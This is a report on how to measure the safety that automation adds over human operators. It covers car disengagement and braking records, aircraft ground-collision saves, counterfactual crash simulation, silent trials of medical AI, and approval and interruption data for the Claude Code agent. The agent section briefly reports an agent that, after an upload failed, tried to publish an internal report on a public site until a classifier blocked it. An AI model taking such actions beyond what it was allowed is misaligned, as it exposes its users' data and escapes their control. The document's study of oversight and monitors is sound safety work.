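A braking event counts if the automation slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The Cadillac's stop averaged 7.1 m/s², which was hard enough to count if an automated driving system had made it on such a road. Regulators care about hard braking because other drivers may not expect it. The California State Assembly paper cites research in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also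 notes that the robotaxi company Cruise had to correct its software after a federal investigation into inappropriate hard braking.

The braking measure is a better measure than disengagements because it uses a numerical threshold instead of the company's opinion. Each report must also give the type of object that made the car brake, and one option is "no recognized object". Those entries are a good place to look for induced risk, since a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people behind it. The rules that the California DMV adopted require companies to report every system failure, even if their simulations predict that no crash would have followed.

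However, the braking count and the mileage cover different roads. Companies report hard braking only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, but they report miles on all public roads without separating them by speed limit. A company that moved its testing from fast roads to 25 mph streets would have fewer reported braking events per mile even if its cars braked exactly as before. California DMV chose the limit because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, which is a good reason to concentrate on them. But calculating a braking rate requires the mileage from those roads alone.

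Records of system failures may leave out the takeovers that matter most. For example, a car with every part working might misjudge a cyclist, and the driver might grab the wheel. The old rule covered this if safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether a bad decision by working software is a "malfunction". The entry must contain the time, the place and a description of the cause, but not the car's speed or software version. The DMV can ask for sensor data from the preceding 30 seconds.

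Immobilisation records have a similar gap, because a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself is not immobilised under the new definition. The California State Assembly paper reports that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more but eventually completed their trips. Many of those stops might not have counted as immobilisations.

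None of the four measures counts the times a safety driver should have taken over and didn't. If this leads to a crash, the company has to report the crash, but otherwise it has nothing to report.

### Why the rate falls

Interventions per mile can fall because the machine has improved, but also because conditions got easier, the definition of an intervention narrowed, or the human became less watchful. Suppose the reviewer in the running example logs 800 interventions over 100,000 actions, down from 1,200 over the same number. Any of the four changes below could explain the drop.

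| What changed | Hazardous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Interventions logged | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 200 |
| The agent improved, halving the hazards | 400 | 400 | 800 | 100 |
| The tasks got easier, halving the hazards | 400 | 400 | 800 | 100 |
| The log now omits harmless actions | 800 | 400 | 800 | 200 |
| The reviewer became less watchful | 600 | 200 | 800 | 400 |

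The number of log entries falls by a third in each case, while the number of harms halves, stays the same or doubles. Better agents and easier tasks produce the same number of harms, so an evaluator can distinguish these two explanations only by knowing which tasks the agent did.

Intervention rates can depend heavily on driving conditions. Paz and colleagues' mail vehicle averaged 414 metres between interventions in summer but 283 in autumn, when students had returned and the routes were busier. The same safety driver made every intervention, so a change of driver cannot explain the difference, though software changes might have contributed. If the seasons had come in the opposite order, the intervention rate would have fallen by almost a third, and the vehicle would have seemed to be improving.

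California's new rules change the definition on a much larger scale. A company that used to report precautionary takeovers and now reports only system failures will probably list fewer events, even if its cars and drivers behave exactly as before.

The human's watchfulness is the hardest of the four to check. Zhao and colleagues argue that it probably declines because the machine improves. A driver who rarely has to act pays less attention to the road and trusts the car more, so is slower to notice a danger and slower to believe that the car won't handle it. Suppose the agent in the example improves and attempts 500 hazardous actions instead of 1,000, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 60% of them instead of 80%. The reviewer now stops 300 and misses 200. If the reviewer still stops 400 harmless actions, the log shrinks from 1,200 entries to 700, but there are as many harms as before.

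Zhao and colleagues also warn against assuming that a falling disengagement rate will keep falling. In earlier work they fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, and they still consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests. But a car's safety depends on its current software, and the latest update may have made it less safe. A model fitted to data from older versions would not show this until failures occurred. They add that judging companies by disengagements encourages them to reduce disengagements, which they can do without making their cars safer.

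*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) gives a useful comparison because the supervised drivers were human. The study followed 25 people learning to drive cars remotely in Las Vegas, from a control station with screens, a steering wheel and pedals. A safety driver sat in each car and could take over. The study examined 183 interventions, across 14,292 km of driving, that followed a mistake by the remote driver. The rate dropped steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off.

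The learners probably did improve. Those with less than 200 km of experience started braking for a sign or light but failed to stop in time about once every 165 km, while more experienced ones did so once every 1,270 km. That is a nearly eightfold difference in a mistake that safety drivers can't easily overlook. But safety drivers may have given experienced trainees more leeway in less clear-cut situations, which the study did not measure. Only 16 of the 25 trainees had data beyond 500 km, so part of the fall could also have come from weaker drivers leaving the sample.

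Hans and Adamy could not establish whether the mistakes would have led to danger if the safety driver had waited, even though they had video of the drives and the trainees announced their intentions aloud. A short description in a company's report is much weaker evidence.

### What makes a save credible

Even when the machine corrects the human, a *save* is a claim that a crash would otherwise have happened. The saves that the F-16's maker credits to Auto GCAS are among the best-known examples. Such a claim is only as strong as the evidence that the system flew the recovery, that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground, and that the pilot would not have pulled up in time.

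Flight data can show whether the pilot or the system flew the recovery, provided it records the system's commands separately from the pilot's stick movements. Watching the aircraft is not enough to tell, as the instructor of the unconscious F-16 student found.

To check whether the jet would have crashed, an analyst can extend its path from the moment before the system acted and see whether it meets the terrain. Auto GCAS uses much the same method to trigger a recovery, so the analyst should use terrain data from a separate source if possible. Otherwise, an error in the system's map could cause a needless recovery and then make that recovery look like a prevented crash.

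The least certain part of the case for a save is usually what the pilot would have done without the system. The evidence is strongest when the pilot was unconscious. A conscious pilot who had not responded to the system's warning may have been distracted, overloaded with tasks or about to respond. The pilot's own account helps, but people are poor judges of what they would have done a second later. The time left to recover is more objective evidence. If the system acts only when a conscious pilot could barely still recover, the pilot is unlikely to have made the save unaided. If it acts early, many of its recoveries will be ones the pilot was about to make. Automatic brakes in trucks have this problem, since the drivers are usually braking already.

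An evaluator can weight each recovery by the probability that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, instead of either counting it as a save or rejecting it. Suppose a system makes ten recoveries. In five, the pilot was unconscious and would certainly have crashed. In the other five, the pilot had already started to pull up, and the evaluator estimates a 20% chance of a crash without the system. The expected number of crashes prevented is 5 + (5 × 0.2) = 6.

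A list of saves also includes only the interventions that were both needed and taken. To estimate added safety, the evaluator needs every activation, including those that interrupted a safe manoeuvre, and every crash that the system caused or failed to prevent. The evaluator also needs the flight hours and some check on whether pilots fly closer to the ground because they know the system is there. If they do, some of the saves are from dangers that would not have arisen without it.

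### Approving and interrupting AI agents

AI coding agents now produce far more intervention records than cars or aircraft do. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user to approve an action before taking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

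Users may well approve actions without reviewing them carefully, but the approval rate alone cannot show this. The reviewer in the running example stops 1,200 of 100,000 actions, an approval rate of 98.8%, and still catches 80% of the hazards. Someone who rejected 3% of actions at random would have a lower approval rate but catch only about 3% of the hazards. Comparing approval rates for actions and plans also gives weak evidence, since a user can reject a safe plan because another approach seems better.

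The 97% also covers only the requests that users see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the instructions that control a computer directly. A user who has turned off these requests never rejects an action, however dangerous it is.

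Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent while it was working in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user. Looking only at approvals or only at interruptions would therefore lead an evaluator to opposite conclusions about whether oversight weakens with experience. Anthropic explains the pattern as a shift from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may be mechanical, because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt.

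Most interruptions are probably not about safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude sorted the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations to check. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories do not separate those from ordinary changes of direction.

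Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that interventions fell because the agent improved, not because people were paying less attention. But an agent that finishes more tasks doesn't necessarily do less damage, since it can complete a task and still delete something important in the process.

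To measure how many dangers users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no real effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The other 910 cases let an evaluator fill in the cell of the table that ordinary logs leave empty, which counts interventions that were needed but not made. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. Zhao and colleagues' concern about supervisors therefore applies here within a single session.

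Anthropic tested *auto mode*, a classifier that blocks risky actions without asking the user about each one, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, including 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed 6 that the testers had refused. The programmer Simon Willison finds the case for auto mode convincing but points out that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic was testing its own product. The human figure may be too low for real work, because the testers were not protecting their own code and had nothing to lose by clicking "approve". The experiment also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Elsewhere, Anthropic cites blocks in about 10% of one customer's sessions as evidence that the classifier is useful, but that figure doesn't show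 how many of the blocks were necessary.

Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are percentages of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so the comparison also depends on how readily the system flags sessions in each mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different work.

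The company also describes three cases in which auto mode intervened. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do. The record shows who intervened and what the agent was about to do, which is more than most driving logs contain. But auto mode was correcting an AI agent, so to credit it with added safety over a human reviewer, an evaluator would have to know whether the employee would have approved the upload. Evaluators can show other reviewers the exact request later, which they can't do with a near-crash, although those reviewers would know less about the project than the employee did.

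New evidence about what users would have caught is becoming scarcer. Since August 14, 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Fewer people now see requests to approve or refuse, so the logs contain fewer of the human decisions an evaluator would need as a baseline.

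## Simulating what would have happened without the intervention

When nobody can observe the operator working without the AI, an evaluator can run a *counterfactual simulation*, which means reconstructing a recorded event on a computer, removing one party's action and rerunning the last few seconds. The choice of whose action to remove determines what the simulation measures.

To estimate how much safety automatic braking added in the Cadillac's crash, the evaluator has to remove the braking from the simulation and let a simulated driver deal with the slow vehicle ahead. Removing a safety driver's takeover and letting the car's software carry on would instead measure what the human adds to the machine. Simulating the crash without the machine is harder, because the evaluator needs a model of the driver, whereas a company can rerun its own software.

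A small error in the model of the operator can change the estimate a great deal. In the running example, suppose the function steps in first on 700 of the 1,000 hazardous cases and prevents harm in all of them. The operator alone misses 20% of hazards, so 140 of those 700 would have ended in harm. The function also causes 40 harms elsewhere, so it prevents a net 100. If the modelled operator misses 30% instead, the net figure is 210 − 40 = 170, and at 10% it is 70 − 40 = 30. An error of ten percentage points in the miss rate therefore changes the estimate by 70%. Even the 20% rate is right only if those 700 cases are no harder for the operator than the rest.

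### Rebuilding the event

The evaluator starts with the position and speed of everyone involved in the seconds before the intervention, and collecting this data can take a lot of manual work. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, reconstructed 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. They marked the other car's outline by hand in the video because the radar data had gaps and sometimes mixed up vehicles.

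Next, the evaluator chooses when the simulation departs from the record. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) explains that deleting the original driver's reaction too early makes the simulated event stop resembling the real one, while deleting it too late leaves in some of the driver's braking, which helps whatever replaces that reaction. In the near-crash study, the team cut the record at the first sign of braking, a deceleration of 0.2 m/s², and held the car's speed constant from there.

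The simulation must start earlier for functions that act early. Crash databases typically hold about five seconds of movement before the impact, which is enough to test emergency braking but not adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A car with adaptive cruise control would have started slowing earlier and might never have reached the situation where the recording begins.

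Other road users also need to react in the simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never has to brake. If the evaluator removes the takeover but replays the car behind as recorded, it hits the slowing car, although a real driver would almost certainly have braked.

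The evaluator then runs the event many times with different human responses, converts each impact speed into a likely injury, and adds up the results, weighting each by the probability of the response. Encounter models for aircraft collision avoidance use the same idea, but they generate artificial encounters instead of replaying real ones.

### Waymo's simulated contacts

Waymo published an early example of simulating what a car would have done if its human operator had not taken over. For each disengagement, it re-ran the software version that had been driving the car to see whether the car would have touched anything. In simulation, the car made no contact in more than 99.9% of cases. The results cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. The paper, by Schwall and colleagues, lists 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated.

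Two of the 29 simulated contacts really happened but would have been somewhat worse without the operator's takeover, so the paper counts them at their simulated severity. In total, 20 contacts really happened, one of them in a car with no operator, and operators avoided another 27. The cars with operators had 19 contacts, compared with 46 in the simulation without them, which gives a risk ratio of about 0.41 for having an operator. The simulated contacts were also more serious. Of the 29, 13 carried at least a 10% chance of some injury, compared with 4 of the other 18 real ones.

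None of these figures measures what the software adds to a driver. Evaluators also can't use the operators' reactions to model an ordinary driver because, as Schwall and colleagues point out, Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, monitored them for drowsiness and gave them nothing to do but watch.

Waymo's models of other road users also produced only one response to each situation, so every event counted as either a contact or no contact. In one simulated collision, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo vehicle's lane at night. The simulated Waymo vehicle braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph because the analysts assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. That assumption may well be right, but if the driver had woken up and swerved in the last second, the collision would have been a near-miss. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge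 that some simulated collisions might not have happened and that some events with no simulated contact might have ended in one. They suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes instead.

### Counting fractions of a collision

Nuro, another self-driving company, did this five years later. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) looks at conflicts in which one road user does something surprising and another has to respond. The modelled responder's reaction time starts at the earliest moment the responder could have noticed the danger. After that time has passed, the modelled responder brakes with increasing force until it reaches a steady deceleration.

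Reaction time varies between people and has the largest effect on how bad the outcome is, so the method uses a whole distribution of reaction times, with different distributions for different kinds of conflict and road user. The main model describes drivers who are sober and watching the road, and a separate one covers the inattentive. For each possible response *i*, the simulation shows whether there is a collision and how much it changes the vehicles' speeds. Between two vehicles, a change of more than about 6 mph counts as an injury collision and anything less as damage only. The score for each severity is then

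fractional collisions = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of response *i*, and cᵢ is 1 if that response ends in a collision of that severity and 0 if it doesn't.

In the paper's example, a cyclist rides past a stop line into the path of a car. The quicker modelled drivers stop in time, slower ones hit the cyclist gently, and the slowest hit hard enough to injure. The probabilities are 50% for no collision, 30% for damage and 20% for injury. The event therefore adds 0.3 damage collisions and 0.2 injury collisions to the total, regardless of what actually happened. Ten such events would add five expected collisions, even if every real driver had stopped.

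Roy-Singh and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 reconstructed collisions and near-collisions, and report that it predicted the real number of collisions to within 1%. The 1% figure comes from 82 SHRP2 scenes, 17 of which were real collisions.

| Severity | Real collisions | Predicted, modelled reactions | Predicted, no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injury level | 0 | 2.08 | 9 |
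| Injury | 10 | 11.92 | 19 |
| Damage only | 7 | 3.16 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |

The model predicts the total number of collisions almost exactly, but not the number at each severity level. It predicts 14 collisions at the two injury levels, where there were 10, and fewer than half as many damage-only collisions as occurred.

The total also depends on which scenes are included. The model gives the 17 real collisions a combined score of 12.6, because some modelled drivers avoid them, and gives the 65 near-collisions a score of 4.56, because some modelled drivers crash. The shortfall and the excess nearly cancel because the sample has about four near-collisions for every collision. The SHRP2 data it was drawn from has about 15. If the same average scores held for all 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions in that data, the method would predict about 59 collisions instead of 33. The team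 chose near-collisions to represent the range of human responses, and collisions may have been harder to avoid in those scenes than in the rest, which would make the excess smaller. Still, a 1% match on a chosen mix of scenes is weak evidence that the method would be accurate for ordinary driving.

The method instead underestimated collisions in the dashcam scenes, which came from a commercial supplier. These scenes included 131 real collisions and only 37 near-collisions, and the method predicted 78.7 collisions, 40% too few. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the mix of collisions and near-collisions, and say that accurate totals require a representative share of near-collisions.

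Nuro then applied the method to 250,000 miles of recorded sensor data, replayed with a newer version of its driving software. The software started six conflicts with other vehicles that carried some risk, for an estimated total of 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 damage collisions. In one, the simulated car began a right turn into traffic and then stopped unnecessarily. The model estimated a 91.5% chance that other drivers would avoid a collision and an 8.5% chance of an injury collision. Fractions are useful here because a count of whole collisions over so few miles would probably have been zero. But a human driver would also have started some conflicts over those miles, and only the excess risk from the software would be induced risk.

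In another 376 conflicts, someone else made the surprising move. Nuro simulated its own software and a modelled human in the same position, and the modelled human did better in only 13. The paper reports an improvement in 96% of conflicts, which seems to include ties. Many of these conflicts were also partly artificial, because the recorded cars couldn't respond to the simulated car's new position, and some cut in where a real driver would have held back.

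Replacing the machine with a modelled human is the right way to simulate the operator alone. Nuro compares that human with the software driving alone, which makes sense for a car with no human driver. For a function that assists a driver, the evaluator also has to simulate the driver and the function together.

Nuro's results also depend on which human the software is compared with. Nuro put its software in the responder's place in 205 reconstructed scenes, and the software had 26 collisions. The real drivers had 103, so the software seems to have prevented 75% of them. The modelled human had 68.4, which lowers the figure to 62%. The lower figure is fairer, since many of the scenes were in the sample only because a real driver had crashed. A different driver, or the same one on another day, would have avoided some of those crashes.

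### Running recorded crashes again with automatic braking

Evaluators of automatic braking often start from crashes in cars that didn't have it. They reconstruct each crash in simulation, add the braking function and compare the outcomes. A major advantage is that they don't have to model what the driver would have done without the function, because they already know that the driver crashed. If the simulated car stops in time, they credit the function with preventing a real crash. If it only slows down, they can use an injury curve to convert the lower impact speed into a lower chance of serious injury.

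However, a file of crashes contains only the operator's failures, so it has no cases in which the function alone would have caused harm. *Prospective Effectiveness Assessment of Road Vehicle Automation Based on Driver Performance Models* (Roesener, Eckstein and Zlocki) lists this as a disadvantage of the method. In the running example, simulating the operator's 200 harms with the function added would show it preventing 140 and leaving 60, a risk ratio of 0.3. The ratio rises to 0.5 when it includes the 40 harms the function induces, which are missing from the file because the operator handled those cases safely.

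Roesener and colleagues also simulate ordinary traffic to estimate how often each type of conflict would arise with automated cars on the road. The risk ratio for a conflict type is the change in severity times the change in frequency. If a function halves the expected injury when another car cuts in, but makes such conflicts 40% more common, the ratio is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Most traffic models describe normal driving, so the team had to add human errors, such as misjudging the time left before a collision.

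Recorded crashes are also scarce, so some researchers create artificial ones by taking near-crashes and deleting the driver's reaction. Olleja tested two automatic braking designs on such crashes and on real ones from a German database. Both designs avoided a larger share of the artificial crashes, because the real ones involved bigger speed differences. In more than half of the real rear-end crashes, the vehicle in front was slower or stationary and had not braked, a situation the method for making artificial crashes could not produce. The German database has the opposite bias, because it includes only crashes in which someone was hurt.

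Even with real crashes, the evaluator needs a driver model if the function relies on the driver to act. Bärgman, Boda and Dozza re-ran 34 rear-end crashes with different driver models in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017). The share of crashes that a collision warning avoided varied greatly between models with different assumptions about how drivers behave, while the estimated benefit of automatic braking hardly changed. This makes sense because a warning only helps if the driver responds to it, but automatic brakes slow the car regardless.

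Driver models still matter for automatic braking. In those 34 cases, the crash itself served as the baseline. When the brakes came on and no crash followed, as in most of the Cadillac study's cases, there is no such baseline, and an evaluator has to use a model to estimate what the driver would have done. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, a 2019 study of protection for cyclists and pedestrians, simulated the car's actions without a driver model and lists this among the things future work should fix.

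### Does the modelled driver brake like a real one?

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on European highways, describes two simulated drivers, both meant to be "competent and careful". They can be used to help judge whether a human could have prevented a given crash. Olleja and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had assessed these driver models, and it used ordinary motorway driving. They tested the models on their 38 near-crashes, in all of which another car had cut in and the real driver had braked in time.

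One simulated driver uses thresholds. It detects a cut-in once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, waits 1.15 seconds, and then brakes hard if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other simulated driver predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger.

| Driver in the simulation | Typical braking compared with the real driver | Crashes in 38 events |
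|---|---|---|
| Real driver | – | 0 |
| Threshold model | 0.5 seconds later | 3 |
| Prediction model | 0.7 seconds earlier | 0 |
| No reaction at all | – | 24 |

The threshold model never braked in four of the events, though none of those ended in a crash. All three of its crashes happened when the other car moved across quickly. Real drivers probably react faster when a situation is more urgent, but this model always waits 1.15 seconds. The prediction model instead brakes too readily, responding to small drifts that most people would ignore. In five events, it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

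The real drivers were not an especially high standard either. In a preprint of the same paper, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) note that 66% of them were under 35 and suspect that they were average or slightly worse drivers overall. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, which makes the threshold model look even worse. However, the researchers excluded near-crashes in which the driver was distracted or steered away instead of braking.

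The study does not estimate the benefit of any function, but its counts show how much the choice of comparison driver can change such an estimate. A function that avoided a crash in all 38 events would appear to prevent 24 crashes compared with a driver who does nothing, 3 compared with the threshold model, and none compared with the prediction model or the real drivers. The correct answer for these events is none, since every real driver avoided a crash without help. Simulating a driver who reacts too slowly overstates the function's benefit, and simulating one who reacts too quickly understates it.

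If the driver model in an approval test reacts too slowly, the test could treat a crash as unpreventable even though an ordinary driver would have avoided it. The crash would then not count against the automated system.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first ask what kinds of driving the developers used to check the human model. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing it on near-crashes and crashes as well as everyday driving, because a model can follow traffic smoothly and still fail in an emergency. Fitting a model to data does not guarantee realistic driving. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) found that highway driver models learned from data crashed and left the road far more often than older rule-based ones, even after calibration. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found the opposite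 error in a model that used a bell curve for variation in behaviour, which consistently produced too few crashes. A model that allowed for more extreme behaviour roughly matched the real crash rate.

The check should also use situations that played no part in building the model. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), for example, tuned a driver model to two kinds of conflict, a vehicle ahead and an oncoming car straying across the road, then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turns out of a side road without giving way.

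Matching one number is not enough, as Nuro's total shows. The reviewer should see braking times, crash counts and severities separately, for a mix of events that resembles real exposure. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a simulator that reproduces the build-up to a crash, from noticing the risk to emergency braking, and where on the car the impact falls. The simulator is useful for testing how a function copes with an imminent crash, but it does not show how often the operator would have got into one.

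The modelled operator must also behave as the baseline operator does in the conditions where the function will work. Olleja found that drivers who follow closely take somewhat fewer long glances away from the road, which lowers their crash risk at a gap of 0.7 seconds by about 25%. An evaluator who modelled those drivers using the glances of people following at a comfortable distance would overestimate their crash risk by about a third, and so overestimate how much safety automatic braking adds.

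No model will be exactly right, so the reviewer should ask for the result under several plausible ones. Where there is no good model, the evaluator can at least set upper and lower limits on the result. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) does this for self-driving cars whose software is secret, by simulating a car that doesn't react and then one that reacts as well as possible. Simulating an operator in the same two ways for the 38 cut-ins would give limits of 24 crashes and zero, a range too wide to be much use. The limits would be closer together for a function that acts only when it is almost too late for a human to help.

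Finally, the evaluator should check whether the simulation uses the same driver with and without the function. Researchers usually do this so that any difference in outcome comes from the function. But it also sets the reliance effect to zero, because the simulated driver never learns that the car will brake by itself. To correct this, the evaluator needs data on how people drive once they are used to the function, rather than better crash modelling.

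## Running the function silently while the human works

A simulation has to assume what the operator would have done without the function. An evaluator can avoid that assumption by running the function on the same live data the operator is using and hiding its output from the operator. Engineers call this *shadow mode* or *silent testing*. In medicine it is usually called a *silent trial*, though *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation".

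A silent run lets the evaluator observe the operator alone, but the evaluator still has to infer how the operator and the function would perform together. If the Cadillac's automatic brakes had been running silently, the log would have recorded how hard the driver hit the vehicle ahead without them, but not how much they would have helped. Running them silently would also have left the driver without automatic braking that might have reduced the impact, so silent runs are best suited to functions that nobody relies on yet.

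### Setting up the run

To measure added safety, the evaluator first freezes the software version and its alert threshold for long enough to score that version. Developers may resist this, because shadow mode is also a good way to improve a product. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Tesla runs driving models in shadow mode in customers' cars, retrains them on the resulting data, and puts the new versions back into shadow mode.

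The function then receives the data it would get in real use, when it would get it. Live data can expose problems that a prepared test set hides. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a silent trial of a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. The model's performance deteriorated because the new patients differed in age and in their mix of left and right kidneys, and because the data format had changed. The paper notes that the team could have saved time by first comparing the new patients with the earlier ones.

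The operator works as usual while the function writes its outputs to a log that the operator can't see. Each entry should include the time at which the alert would have reached the operator, and the function's numerical score, which lets the evaluator try other thresholds later. Afterwards, someone who has seen neither the operator's decision nor the function's output judges whether each case was hazardous.

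### Counting hits and misses together

In the running example, the operator catches 800 of the 1,000 hazards, and the function catches 700. The evaluator can now sort the hazards by whether the operator, the function, both, or neither caught them.

| | Function catches | Function misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator catches | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Operator misses | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

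The function catches 100 of the operator's 200 misses, fewer than the 140 expected from its standalone score of 70%, because many of the hazards that are hard for the operator are also hard for the function. Even if the operator acts on every alert, harm falls from 200 to 100, so alerts can directly reduce harm by at most 50%, rather than 70%. The other 600 correct alerts concern hazards that the operator catches anyway.

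On the 700 hazards that the function catches, the operator therefore misses 14%, not the 20% assumed in the earlier simulation.

The trial value of 100 harms for the joint system is therefore a best case, which assumes that the operator acts on every useful alert and the function causes no harm. The joint system could do better only if the alerts also freed the operator to catch some of the 100 hazards that the operator and the function both miss.

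The table also helps in deciding whether to remove the human. The function alone would leave 300 harms, 100 more than the operator alone, because it misses 200 hazards that the operator catches.

A silent run needs many operator misses to estimate the function's catch rate precisely, and good operators produce few. With 5,000 cases instead of 100,000, the example would contain about ten misses. If the function caught five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 19% to 81%.

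### Cases that nobody checks

To fill in the table, the evaluator has to find all 1,000 hazards among 100,000 cases. Checking every case takes a lot of work, so evaluators often check only the flagged ones, which can badly distort the result.

| Cases checked | Hazards found | Operator's apparent misses | Of those, caught by the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 200 | 100 (50%) |
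| Only those the operator flagged | 800 | 0 | – |
| Those either one flagged | 900 | 100 | 100 (100%) |

If the evaluator checks only the cases the operator flagged, the operator seems to miss nothing, and anyone who treats unflagged cases as harmless will count the function's 100 most valuable catches, the hazards the operator missed, as false alarms. Checking every case that either one flagged reveals those 100 catches but leaves out the 100 hazards that both missed, so the function seems to eliminate all harm. Medical statisticians call this kind of error *verification bias*.

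One remedy is to check every flagged case and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the function also flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless cases. That leaves about 94,000 cases that neither the function nor the operator flags, and roughly one in 940 of these is a hazard. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one hazard and a sample of 10,000 about 11. Even the larger sample would give only a rough estimate of the total. The evaluator can find more hazards for the same effort by sampling more heavily from cases that scored just below the alert threshold, then weighting the results to correct for this.

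In medicine, checking a case can require another test on the patient. Joshi and colleagues give the example of AI that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which human experts cannot do. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs 20 times as much as an ECG and is a tenth as common. Hospitals therefore know whether a patient has the disease only if a doctor ordered the scan, but the AI could add most for the other patients. A silent run on every ECG would flag some of them, but the hospital would have to scan them to find out whether the AI was right. The run would then no longer be silent for those patients, so the team should decide beforehand what it will do when a logged result means that someone may be in danger.

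Sometimes evaluators treat the operator's own decision as the correct answer. In their trial on infants' kidneys, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (*The silent trial*, 2022) counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on patients' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines. By this definition, a surgeon who wrongly decides against operating has not missed an obstruction. The trial can therefore show how well the model agrees with surgeons, but not whether it would catch their mistakes.

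Treatment can also hide whether a prediction was correct. Poursoltan and colleagues describe evaluating a silent model for sepsis or clinical deterioration by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. If a nurse notices a patient getting worse and treatment prevents the crisis, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. A cluster of apparent false alarms among patients treated soon afterwards is a warning sign of this problem.

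In the running example, an evaluator who recognised hazards only by the harm they caused would find the operator's 200 misses but count 600 of the function's correct alerts as false. The estimate of added safety would still be right, since the function catches 100 of those 200. However, the function would appear to raise far more false alarms than it does, and a hospital might reject it for that reason.

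### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

Hospitals have no agreed way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a global review that found huge variation in how teams conduct the trials and what they measure. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, calls the lack of guidance concerning because AI models can be unpredictable without thorough testing.

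Evidence from live use, the stage after silent running, is also thin. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for studies of how clinical AI performs and is overseen after development, and found 18 that met its criteria. Only some of those covered live use, so there have been few chances to check whether good silent results carry over to it.

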